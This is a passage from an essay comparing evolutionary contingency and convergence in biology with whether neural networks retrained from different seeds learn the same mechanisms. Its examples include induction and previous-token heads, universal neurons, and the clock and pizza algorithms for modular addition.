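The greatest advantage is that researchers can repeat a training run exactly, or with one thing changed. Gould accepted that nobody could do this with life on Earth. Even when biologists find the same trait in distant species, the cases are not fully independent, because all known species share an origin. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, describes two insects and a mite that separately acquired the ability to make carotenoid pigments, which was possible because all three already had the substances needed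 to make them. Engineers can decide what two training runs share, which makes laws much easier to test in networks.

### What happens when evolution runs again

Gould based his case for contingency on the Burgess Shale, a deposit of fossils from the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. Many of the body plans preserved there have died out, and he saw no sign that the survivors had been better built. He thought mass extinctions were more like lotteries. If a small animal called *Pikaia* had died out, there might be no vertebrates. Orgogozo quotes his view of living things as a "subset of workable, but basically fortuitous, survivals among a much larger set".

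The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who had worked on the same fossils, replied in *The Crucible of Creation*, which American Scientist's *Cambrian Conflict* (1998) described as an assault on Gould's interpretation. As Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) summarise his position in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, evolution repeats itself because life on Earth has a finite set of niches and there are finitely many engineering solutions to the problems of living in them. Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. The comparison suits gradient descent even better, but just as drops that land on opposite sides of a watershed may reach different oceans, networks that start training with different weights may reach different solutions.

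Many examples support Conway Morris. According to Orgogozo, at least 49 lineages of animals independently evolved organs for detecting light. But she also points out that such lists are weakened by biologists' tendency to pick a case of convergence first and look for the shared conditions afterwards. White fur seems an obvious adaptation to snow if we look only at white animals, but the snow flea also lives on snow and is dark. We also can't say that evolution took few of the available paths without some idea of how many there were. Gould and Conway Morris were also partly answering different questions. Fast swimmers might be streamlined in every replay of evolution without any of them being dolphins, in which case Gould would be right about the animals and Conway Morris about their shape.

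Laboratory experiments can replay much shorter stretches of evolution. Xie and colleagues used the BCL-2 family of proteins, which help to control whether a cell destroys itself. Some members of the family bind to two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, and others bind only to BID. The group started with two human proteins and four reconstructed ancestors. Three of the six bound both partners and had to evolve to stop binding NOXA, while the other three had to evolve to start binding it. Viruses carried the genes and multiplied well only if the protein bound as required. The group evolved each protein four separate times, each time for four days, which is about 100 rounds of viral replication.

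All 24 runs produced the required binding, but the changes in the proteins mostly differed between runs. The runs produced 100 new amino acids, at 75 positions, that reached a frequency above 5%, and 73 of these appeared in only one run. Because of chance, two runs from the same protein differed on average in 78% of the changes they had acquired. Two runs from different proteins under the same selection differed in 92%. By a separate measure of genetic variation, chance added 30% on average, and the difference in starting protein added a further 80%. The effect of the starting protein, which is path dependence, grew as the starting proteins became more distantly related.

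They also found out why. When they moved mutations that had worked in one protein into another, 11 of 12 transplants failed, because older differences between the proteins changed what the new mutations did. Chance mattered because several sets of mutations could do the same job. Some outcomes did repeat. In another test, four populations of the human BCL-2 protein evolved with no pressure to bind NOXA or to avoid it. The group picked out 12 variants that had gained NOXA binding anyway, and 11 had the same mutation. Selection for NOXA binding had also favoured this mutation, so it seems to have recurred mainly because there were few alternatives.

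The agreement in function is less impressive than it sounds because the experiment selected for function, but selection didn't guarantee it. When the group selected for a combination that never arose in history, binding NOXA but not BID, the human MCL-1 protein evolved it readily. Two variants descended from human BCL-2 died out under the same conditions, even though they started with the same binding as MCL-1.

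An earlier experiment with a plant virus found a similar split. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena, 2013) describes 60 lineages of tobacco etch virus with six different histories. Some had passed 15 times through a single host species, and others had alternated between two. All 60 then passed through tobacco plants 15 times. By the end, the differences in how well the lineages infected plants and how much harm they did had largely disappeared. Earlier infectivity predicted later infectivity on only one of four host species.

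The genomes kept more of their history. Of the 94 mutations from the first phase, 68 were still present after the second, and the genetic distance between lineages with different histories grew by 91%. That growth is weak evidence of path dependence, because the distance between lineages with the same history grew by 90%, which chance alone could explain. Better evidence is that the histories furthest apart before the second phase, on tobacco, tended to remain the furthest apart afterwards.

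The result for infectivity and harm also has an exception. Bedhomme and colleagues left out the lineages that had lived only on pepper plants. Nine of these survived the first phase, but five could no longer infect tobacco and two produced only local lesions. In a separate experiment, the two that produced lesions still could not spread through the plant after 15 more transfers. For these lineages, history had a large effect on what the virus could do. A study that compares only networks that trained successfully would miss this kind of effect.

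A network's weights correspond roughly to the genetic sequence, and its behaviour to the function. Circuits are somewhere in between, and biologists have found more repetition at intermediate levels than in the sequence. In one experiment that Orgogozo describes, 115 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* adapted to a temperature of 42.2 °C. They acquired over 1,000 mutations, most of which seemed to affect two molecular pathways. In another, yeast populations adapted to a shortage of sulfate. Researchers sequenced 16 clones, and 15 had extra copies of the gene for a protein that brings sulfate into the cell. The sixteenth had mutations within that gene.

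Other outcomes are rare even at the level of function. In a long-running experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*, only one evolved the ability to live on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after about 31,000 generations. The biologists had frozen samples throughout the experiment, much as engineers save checkpoints, and could restart evolution from them. The ability was much more likely to evolve again from samples frozen shortly before it first appeared, because some earlier mutations had prepared the way. The biologists could not have discovered this from the population's final state alone.

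Lineages can differ because their environments differ, as well as by chance. Tobler and colleagues studied ten lineages of fish that had independently colonised springs full of toxic hydrogen sulfide. For each of the 45 pairs of lineages, they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in the same way, and found between 0 and 412. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate shared more of these shifts, but closely related pairs shared no more than distantly related ones. A biologist who knew only that all the springs contained sulfide would have attributed more of the variation to chance. The evidence is correlational, so unmeasured differences between the springs could still be responsible. Researchers can rule out this problem when they retrain networks by using exactly the same data, which is another reason to expect clearer answers from retraining than from nature.

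### Does selection for function produce understandable circuits?

The systems biologist Uri Alon is more hopeful. Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019), in *Network motifs and their origins*, credit Milo, Alon and colleagues with introducing the idea of network motifs in 2002. Alon acknowledges in his textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* that evolution tinkers at random, but he argues that it "converges again and again onto a defined set of circuit elements". If so, biological circuits have general laws even though no one designed them.

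John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, summarised the evidence in *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits* (2019). Uri Alon, who wrote the book, counted patterns in a network of 424 *E. coli* genes with 519 connections. Forty genes regulated themselves, compared with about one expected by chance, and there were 42 feed-forward loops, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. In a feed-forward loop, one gene controls a second, and both control a third. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* (2003) describes what the loop does when all three connections are activating. If the third gene needs both of the others, the loop does not respond to brief signals, because they end before the second gene's product has built up. It switches off quickly when a long signal ends, because losing the first gene's signal is enough to stop the third.

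The counts are the weaker part of the argument, because a pattern can be common without being useful. Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, found that common patterns were about as frequent in corresponding random networks as in several large biological ones. When a cell accidentally makes an extra copy of a gene and the DNA that controls it, one regulator ends up controlling two genes. *Dynamic Changes in Subgraph Preference Profiles of Crucial Transcription Factors* (2006) suggests that such copying may explain why patterns with one regulator and many targets are so common. According to *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020), the standard methods for deciding whether a motif is significant rest on incorrect assumptions.

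Alon's other argument does not depend on counting. Cells are noisy, and few designs work reliably in spite of noise. Suppose a cell has to measure a signal outside it, but its number of receptors, R, varies by chance. One solution is for the receptors both to activate and to deactivate a messenger molecule inside the cell, at rates aR and dR that depend on the signal. The active share of the messenger, s, settles where the two processes balance:

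aR(1 − s) = dRs, so s = a/(a + d)

R cancels out, so the reading no longer depends on the number of receptors. Without this explanation, a receptor that undoes its own work would look like a pointless accident. Wentworth also describes a computer search for chemical systems that could lay out a body plan reliably. Only a few small regions of the possible settings worked, and they all used much the same mechanism. Like the geometry of virus shells, this scarcity of workable designs limits what evolution can produce, whatever its history.

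Wentworth once believed there was no reason to expect organisms or deep neural networks to have structure that humans could understand, since nobody designed either to be understood. Alon's book was a major reason he changed his mind. Biology is a good answer to that particular pessimism because it shows that a system can be understandable without a designer. But it gives no positive evidence about neural networks, and the review offers none.

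Alon's argument may not carry over fully to neural networks. Much of it rests on molecular noise, but a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. Variation in the training data may still favour robust solutions, though perhaps different ones. Olah also notes that the usual methods for finding motifs assume that most possible connections are absent, whereas in an ordinary neural network nearly every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

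Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, got around this by removing connections. They trained 350 networks from different random weights to control the flight of a simulated hawkmoth, then repeatedly deleted weak connections and retrained until 98% of the connections were gone. Every pattern they counted was much more or much less common than in randomly wired networks, typically by over ten standard deviations. The patterns' relative frequencies were also similar across the 350 networks. Chains of connections were rare, and patterns in which several connections met at one neuron were common.

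This shows that some statistics of the wiring stay similar when the seed changes, but it is a weak test of Alon's argument. The random networks matched the trained ones only in the number of neurons and connections in each layer. Suppose that ten connections lead into two neurons. If each neuron receives five, there are 20 pairs of connections that meet, and if one neuron receives all ten, there are 45. Concentrating the connections on a few neurons therefore produces an excess of converging pairs, and deleting weak connections might concentrate them whatever the network had learned. Zahn and colleagues did not try to connect the patterns to what the networks do. Their networks also could not contain Alon's two most striking motifs, because no neuron can feed back to itself and no connection can skip a layer, as a feed-forward loop requires.

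Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. They trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's picture, starting from random weights in an equivalent architecture.

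The two pictures look identical, but the networks build them differently. In the bred network, the left–right symmetry of the skull appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth while the rest remains recognisable as a skull. In the trained network, the symmetry does not appear until the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture in no obviously meaningful way. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images.

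The trained network draws its picture perfectly, so pressure to perform a function was not enough to give it the tidy parts that Alon's argument would lead us to expect. But the comparison doesn't show that gradient descent caused the disorder, because the Picbreeder networks also grew from smaller ones, and visitors to the site chose whatever interested them instead of pursuing a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues expect similar disorder when an evolutionary algorithm is given a single fixed goal. A network that draws one picture is also very different from a language model.

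## Does training the same network again produce the same mechanism?

Retraining a network with only the random seed changed is the direct test of Beatty's stronger kind of contingency, in which one starting point can lead to different outcomes. Before running this test, researchers have to decide when two mechanisms count as the same.

### When two circuits count as the same

Trott takes his criterion from neurophysiology. Neural circuits vary a good deal between animals, so neuroscientists compare cells in several ways, including which genes they express, what they seem to do and what they connect to. He proposes five axes along which circuits in two models might correspond. The examples in the table use tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

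| Axis | What the two circuits share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job their parts do | Both models have heads that find the earlier occurrence of the current token |
| Developmental | When they form in training | Both sets of heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where they are in the network | Both are in layer 3, or both are about halfway up |
| Relational | How they connect to other parts | Both use the output of a head in an earlier layer |
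| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Both occupy the same region of weight space |

According to Trott, only the functional axis is strictly necessary. A generalisation can also hold or fail on each of the others, which makes "Is this circuit universal?" a less useful question than it looks. For example, a circuit might form at the same point in training in every seed, but in a different layer each time.

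Induction heads do well on four of the five axes. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar times and at similar relative depths, and they work with a head that attends to the previous token. This last similarity counts for little, because the definition of an induction circuit already includes the previous-token head. Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads do well. They operate on tokens, which the network itself processes, rather than on categories that humans devised. They also clearly help predict the next token, which is what training rewards. If he is right, researchers could make falsifiable predictions about which mechanisms will recur.

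### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott's own experiment used previous-token heads, which are simpler than induction heads. He gave each head a score for each sentence:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention at token i that goes to the token just before it. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1. He measured nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using sentences from ten English stories. He recorded the highest-scoring head at each of 16 checkpoints in every run.

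The score rose sharply at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variance. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two different sizes. Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores.

The R² slightly overstates how closely the runs agree. The score starts low and ends high in every run, so one curve will fit well as long as all the runs rise in roughly the same period. Most of the 16 checkpoints fall at or before step 1,000, but there are none between steps 512 and 1,000, so two runs that rose a few hundred steps apart could look simultaneous. Even so, a mechanism that depended heavily on chance would have formed early in some runs, late in others and never in the rest, and Trott saw nothing like that.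 The effect of size is also encouraging for anyone looking for laws, because it lets them predict which way the curve should move for a model nobody has measured yet.

The heads' positions were much less regular. In the 14-million-weight model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there was only a weak tendency towards the middle layers. The positional findings also changed when Trott scored heads by comparing attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, although the developmental findings stayed the same.

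He measured only where the heads attend. A head can attend to the previous token without any later part of the network using its output, so the experiment provides a lot of evidence about the developmental axis but no definite evidence about the functional one. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott tried a harder case, looking for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. They checked nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model at all 154 checkpoints. *Position* (2026), by Biderman, Khan and colleagues, reports that the layers of the most important heads varied with the seed here too.

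### How many neurons recur?

Some neurons have counterparts in models trained from other seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and correlated the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in another. Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation and belonged to a small number of families. Some switch off attention heads, some make the next-token prediction more or less certain, and some raise or lower the chance that the next token belongs to a particular set.

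Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using a smaller sample of 5 million tokens. Their measure for a neuron is its excess correlation:

excess = (best correlation with any neuron in the other model) − (best correlation after randomly mixing that model's neurons)

The subtraction is needed because one of a layer's thousands of neurons may match fairly well by luck. Mixing the neurons destroys whatever is special about each one, so the best match after mixing shows how good a lucky match can be. If a neuron's best match is 0.8 before mixing and 0.2 after, its excess is 0.6. Nandan and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

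By that standard, 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps and 5.7% after 300,000. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. At 300,000 steps, it is 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. Each figure is also an average over comparisons with one other model at a time, so the share of neurons with a match in all four other models cannot be higher and is probably lower.

The universal neurons are a fairly stable group, and the model's predictions depend on them. More than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. Removing them changed the predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the other neurons had little effect. If that is right, GPT-2 hardly needs 94% of its neurons, which is surprising enough that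 somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone builds on it.

The low share of universal neurons, 5.7%, doesn't show that the seeds learned different features. Two seeds could learn the same feature but spread it over different neurons, and a comparison of single neurons would miss it.

### When the algorithm outlasts its parts

Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced the circuits for several simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Even within one training run, the attention heads that did a given job sometimes changed, but the algorithm they carried out together stayed the same. The algorithms and the types of component also tended to recur across model sizes. The number of components in a circuit grew with model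 size and could fluctuate considerably during training, even while the algorithm did not change.

This is only indirect evidence about chance, because the main comparisons are between checkpoints and between sizes. But it does show that a generalisation about particular heads can stop being true of the same network after a little more training. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description, and that a scientific theory has to describe mechanisms at a level where they don't vary.

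That advice is sensible, but it could make universality too easy to achieve. Any two language models have the same mechanism if the description is vague enough ("it uses the earlier text to predict the next token"). A description of an algorithm has to be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. A description of induction, for example, should let us predict what the model will do with a repeated sequence it has never seen, and what will happen if someone removes the head that supplies the previous token. As Biderman and colleagues also point out, averaging over seeds assumes that the differences between seeds are noise, but sometimes they aren't.

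### Runs that fall into clusters

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the last bracket in a sequence of properly matched brackets. They trained each design from 40 random starts. Every network was at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns differed almost as much as random patterns would. This could be another case where different parts perform the same computation, as researchers have found in networks that do modular addition. The differences are a more serious problem for laws if the networks also behave differently on some inputs.

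Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found such a case with BERT, a language model from Google. They compared copies of BERT that had been trained further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began this training with the same weights, except in a small final layer that gives the answer. The seed set only that layer's starting weights and the order of the examples.

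The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. They differed on pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", where the words are the same but the second sentence does not follow from the first. Some copies largely ignored word order and wrongly classified the second sentence as following from the first, while others took account of syntax.

Juneja and colleagues then compared the weights. Given two trained copies with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they measured the loss at points on the straight line between them:

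θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

If the loss stays low all the way between two copies, they lie in the same basin. If it rises in between, a ridge separates them. Copies that used the same strategy tended to share a basin, with ridges separating them from copies that used the other strategy. A method for re-ordering the neurons found nothing to improve, so the ridges do not seem to result from how the neurons are numbered. Copies near the middle of a basin became more firmly settled there as training continued, so more training would probably not have brought copies in different basins together. A few copies near the edge did drift towards the larger, syntax-sensitive cluster.

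Juneja and colleagues also report a significant difference in accuracy between the two clusters on ordinary sentences, so this is not quite a case of different mechanisms with equal performance. They inferred the strategies from behaviour and did not trace any circuits. The result is still striking, because the runs separated even though nearly all their starting weights were identical.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, also looked inside the networks. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject sequences of brackets, and chose training data that fitted two rules perfectly. One rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. The sequence `())(` passes only the first rule, and the training data contained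 no sequences of this kind. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. The researchers then tested the networks on sequences that pass only the first rule.

The 270 networks varied in depth, number of heads and weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training. Each combination had 15 runs, from five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. Many of the networks clustered around one rule or the other. On the unfamiliar sequences, some followed a third rule and accepted anything that began with an opening bracket, though they could not have been using that rule alone on the familiar sequences.

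Depth and weight decay had the largest effects, but the seed mattered too. Among networks with one layer and no weight decay, 18 of 30 used the first-bracket rule and the other 12 counted brackets. These 30 differed only in their seeds and in having two or four heads, and the number of heads had no significant effect on the outcome. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay counted brackets. Among some of the deeper networks, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences by more than 90 percentage points. The starting weights and the data order mattered about equally.

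These results show that the set-up does not always determine the mechanism, but researchers can still generalise about them. The one-layer networks all learned one of two rules, and "about 60% of runs without weight decay use the first bracket" is a rough law about frequencies (with 30 runs, the true share could easily be anywhere from 42% to 77%). When weight decay was added, the outcome no longer depended on the seed. A conditional law with a short if-clause could therefore also cover how much chance matters.

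Li and colleagues also found a regularity about mechanisms that held across seeds. Some attention heads mark the places where a sequence breaks the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar data mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar data. But when the researchers flattened the attention so that the heads no longer picked anything out, networks with one type of head got worse at applying the rule, while networks with the other, more common type got better. The more common type therefore predicts that a network will follow the rule but makes it follow the rule less well, which illustrates Raerinne's warning about barometers. This is fine for Li and colleagues, who were after prediction, but a law would also have to predict the effects of interventions correctly.

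All of these networks are tiny. Li and colleagues expect larger scale to reduce the effect of random variation without eliminating it.

### Are the differences only a rotation?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes that models trained from different random seeds differ much less than they appear to. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. McCann suggests that the models learn the same features but write them into this stream in different coordinates, like two maps of one city with north pointing in different directions.

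It is easy to see why this could happen. Suppose a layer reads the stream x through weights W, so that it receives Wx. Now rotate the stream to x′ = Rx, where R is a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, which means that RᵀR = I, the matrix that changes nothing. If the weights change to W′ = WRᵀ, then

W′x′ = WRᵀRx = Wx

and the layer receives exactly what it did before. Apart from some complications with the steps that rescale the stream, the rotated network behaves identically, so training has little reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another.

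McCann tested the idea on nine seeds of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, and on a toy model, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. When McCann applied a dictionary from one Pythia seed to another, it reconstructed the activations worse than guessing their average from the third layer on. After McCann applied the rotation that best lined up the two seeds' activations, the dictionary accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance.

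The rotations themselves looked random. The distance between a rotation R and no rotation at all satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where d is the number of dimensions and tr(R), the sum of R's diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation in many dimensions. Pythia's stream has 512 dimensions, so a random rotation should be about √1024 = 32 away. McCann measured an average of 31.99. If so, the coordinates are purely a matter of chance, and a researcher can remove that chance with one matrix multiplication.

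The dictionary's recovery is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In the toy model, McCann also gave the dictionary random noise with the same average and covariance (how the numbers vary together) as real activations. The dictionary accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance in the noise. A rotation can line up the covariance of two seeds, so it might restore most of the score even if the features don't match.

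A better test is whether the same feature becomes active on the same text in both seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation was close to zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore improves the match, but it still leaves most of the variation in a typical feature's activity unexplained.

Another of McCann's findings fits badly with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate dictionary on each seed, at least 99% of the features in the middle layers had a partner pointing in a broadly similar direction in the other seed's dictionary, before any rotation. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave almost every direction nearly at right angles to where it was. Among about 4,000 dictionary entries, the best accidental match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 (where 1 means the same direction), whereas McCann's matches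 averaged over 0.9. Perhaps the dictionaries resembled each other because they began training from the same random numbers. Dictionaries are uncertain evidence here anyway, because even two trained on the same activations can learn different features.

If the proposal is right, features are still universal to a large extent, and a researcher who had labelled the features of one seed could reuse many of the labels for another. Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour, might also transfer. McCann found that they don't work as intended when moved between Pythia seeds without a correction, and predicts that rotating them first would help. Nobody knows yet whether any of this holds for models with 10 billion weights or more.

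Aligning networks trained from different seeds would help less with circuits. In the toy model, McCann aligned pairs of networks as well as possible and used one to predict how much removing each of ten components would harm the other. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 that McCann had set as the standard. The conditions were favourable, because the networks shared their input and output weights.

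The neuron counts support the same conclusion. Each neuron responds to a weighted sum of the stream, and as the equation above shows, a rotation leaves such sums unchanged. If two seeds differed only by a rotation, every neuron in one would have an exact match in the other. Nandan and colleagues found matches for about one in eighteen. They studied GPT-2, not Pythia, but unless the two families are very different, seeds can at most share what is in the stream while using different neurons to compute it.

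A rotation also cannot explain the clusters. It changes a network's coordinates without changing its answers, so two of Li and colleagues' networks that disagree about whether to accept `())(` have learned different rules.

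## Can the same behaviour come from different mechanisms?

Li and colleagues could tell which of their bracket networks had learned different rules, because those networks gave different answers on suitably chosen test sequences. Laws about mechanisms would be harder to find if two networks could give the same answer to every possible input and still work differently inside. Modular addition is a good task for studying this, since a researcher can check every input. Addition modulo 7 works like a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. Six hours after 3 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 3 + 6 = 2.

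### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about size or order. It learned to turn the symbols into positions on a circle and to add by rotating. The steps below show how this works for 3 + 6 modulo 7.

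1. Place the numbers on a circle. One step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6.
2. Combine the two rotations. The total is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2.
3. Score every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the total. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all the others.

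The network stores positions as cosines and sines, so it carries out the second step with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For inputs a and b, modulus p and candidate c, the score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The example used k = 1. With k = 2, each step is 102.9 degrees, so 3 is at 308.6 degrees and 6 is at 257.1. These angles add up to one full turn plus 205.7 degrees, which is the position of 2 on this second circle.

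A network gains by using several frequencies at once, because each one gives its second-highest score to different wrong answers. These are the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7:

| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

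For addition modulo 113, a single frequency would give some wrong answers a score of 0.998, only slightly below the right answer's score of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies, and five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

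### Which frequencies a network learns

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds. All five networks used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies:

- first network: 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
- seed 1: 2, 9, 19, 31
- seed 2: 40, 44, 53
- seed 3: 31, 45, 49, 52
- seed 4: 17, 32, 42, 51

That makes 17 different frequencies, none of which appears in more than two networks. No law could predict which ones the next network will use. If we multiply every number by 3, modulo 113, the addition table stays correct, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), and the network's task is unchanged, because its inputs are arbitrary symbols. But the relabelling turns each frequency into another one, and since 113 is prime, for any two frequencies there is a multiplier that turns one into the other. Nothing in the task therefore favours 14 over 35, and the choice has to come from the starting weights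 or from the random selection of training pairs. By the same argument, each frequency should turn up about equally often over many runs.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. They trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, a task with 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of waves at all 11, which grow at different rates during training. Let φ be a wave's phase (how far it is shifted) in the weights leading into the neuron, and ψ its phase in the weights leading out. The wave's growth rate depends on cos(2φ − ψ), so a wave that starts out large, with 2φ close to ψ, soon outgrows the others in that neuron. The paper proves this for a simplified network with small starting weights.

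This is again either chance or path dependence, depending on whether the starting weights count as starting conditions. A claim about the whole population of neurons holds from one seed to the next, even though claims about single neurons fail. With 512 neurons, all 11 frequencies appear at similar strengths, with their phases spread evenly around the circle.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that use different frequencies differ only mildly, because they run the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger difference in networks that add modulo 59. It calls the algorithm described above the "clock" and presents a second one, the "pizza".

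The pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, the midpoint is close to the centre, at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, which again is the position of 2. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the midpoint is on the rim at 51.4 degrees, in exactly the opposite direction. The midpoints for 0 + 2 and 4 + 5 are on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has a different line, so the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite slices it is in.

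The clock has to multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy for a network to compute, since one neuron can pass on the positive values and another the negative ones with their sign flipped. Absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

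clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, so the pizza algorithm is unreliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. Using several frequencies makes up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

Zhong and colleagues examined one clock network and one pizza network. Both were perfectly accurate when intact, but their accuracy differed once the researchers removed most of their circles. With three circles left, the clock network still got everything right, whereas the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, and to 32.8% with only one. The pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

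The architecture strongly influenced which algorithm a network learned. Attention can multiply, so Zhong and colleagues built networks in which they could weaken it. They replaced each head's attention pattern M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J gives every position the same weight. Networks with a high α mostly learned the clock and those with a low α mostly learned the pizza, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks the change came at a higher α, perhaps because extra width helps the other layers more than attention. This is a conditional regularity with a short if-clause, which is the kind Sober's proposal needs.

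However, it covers a minority of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles clean enough to meet the standard set by Zhong and colleagues, who left most of the other networks for future work. Some of those networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that the clock and the pizza are much closer than they look. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at what the neurons receive just after the attention step. To a good approximation, a neuron with frequency k receives

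cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are its phases for the two inputs. If the phases are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The neuron's input depends on a and b only through the two bracketed terms, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. A network with equal phases has therefore taken the first step of the pizza algorithm. In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly always close to equal, whether attention was constant or learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same flat disc of midpoints in both. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice.

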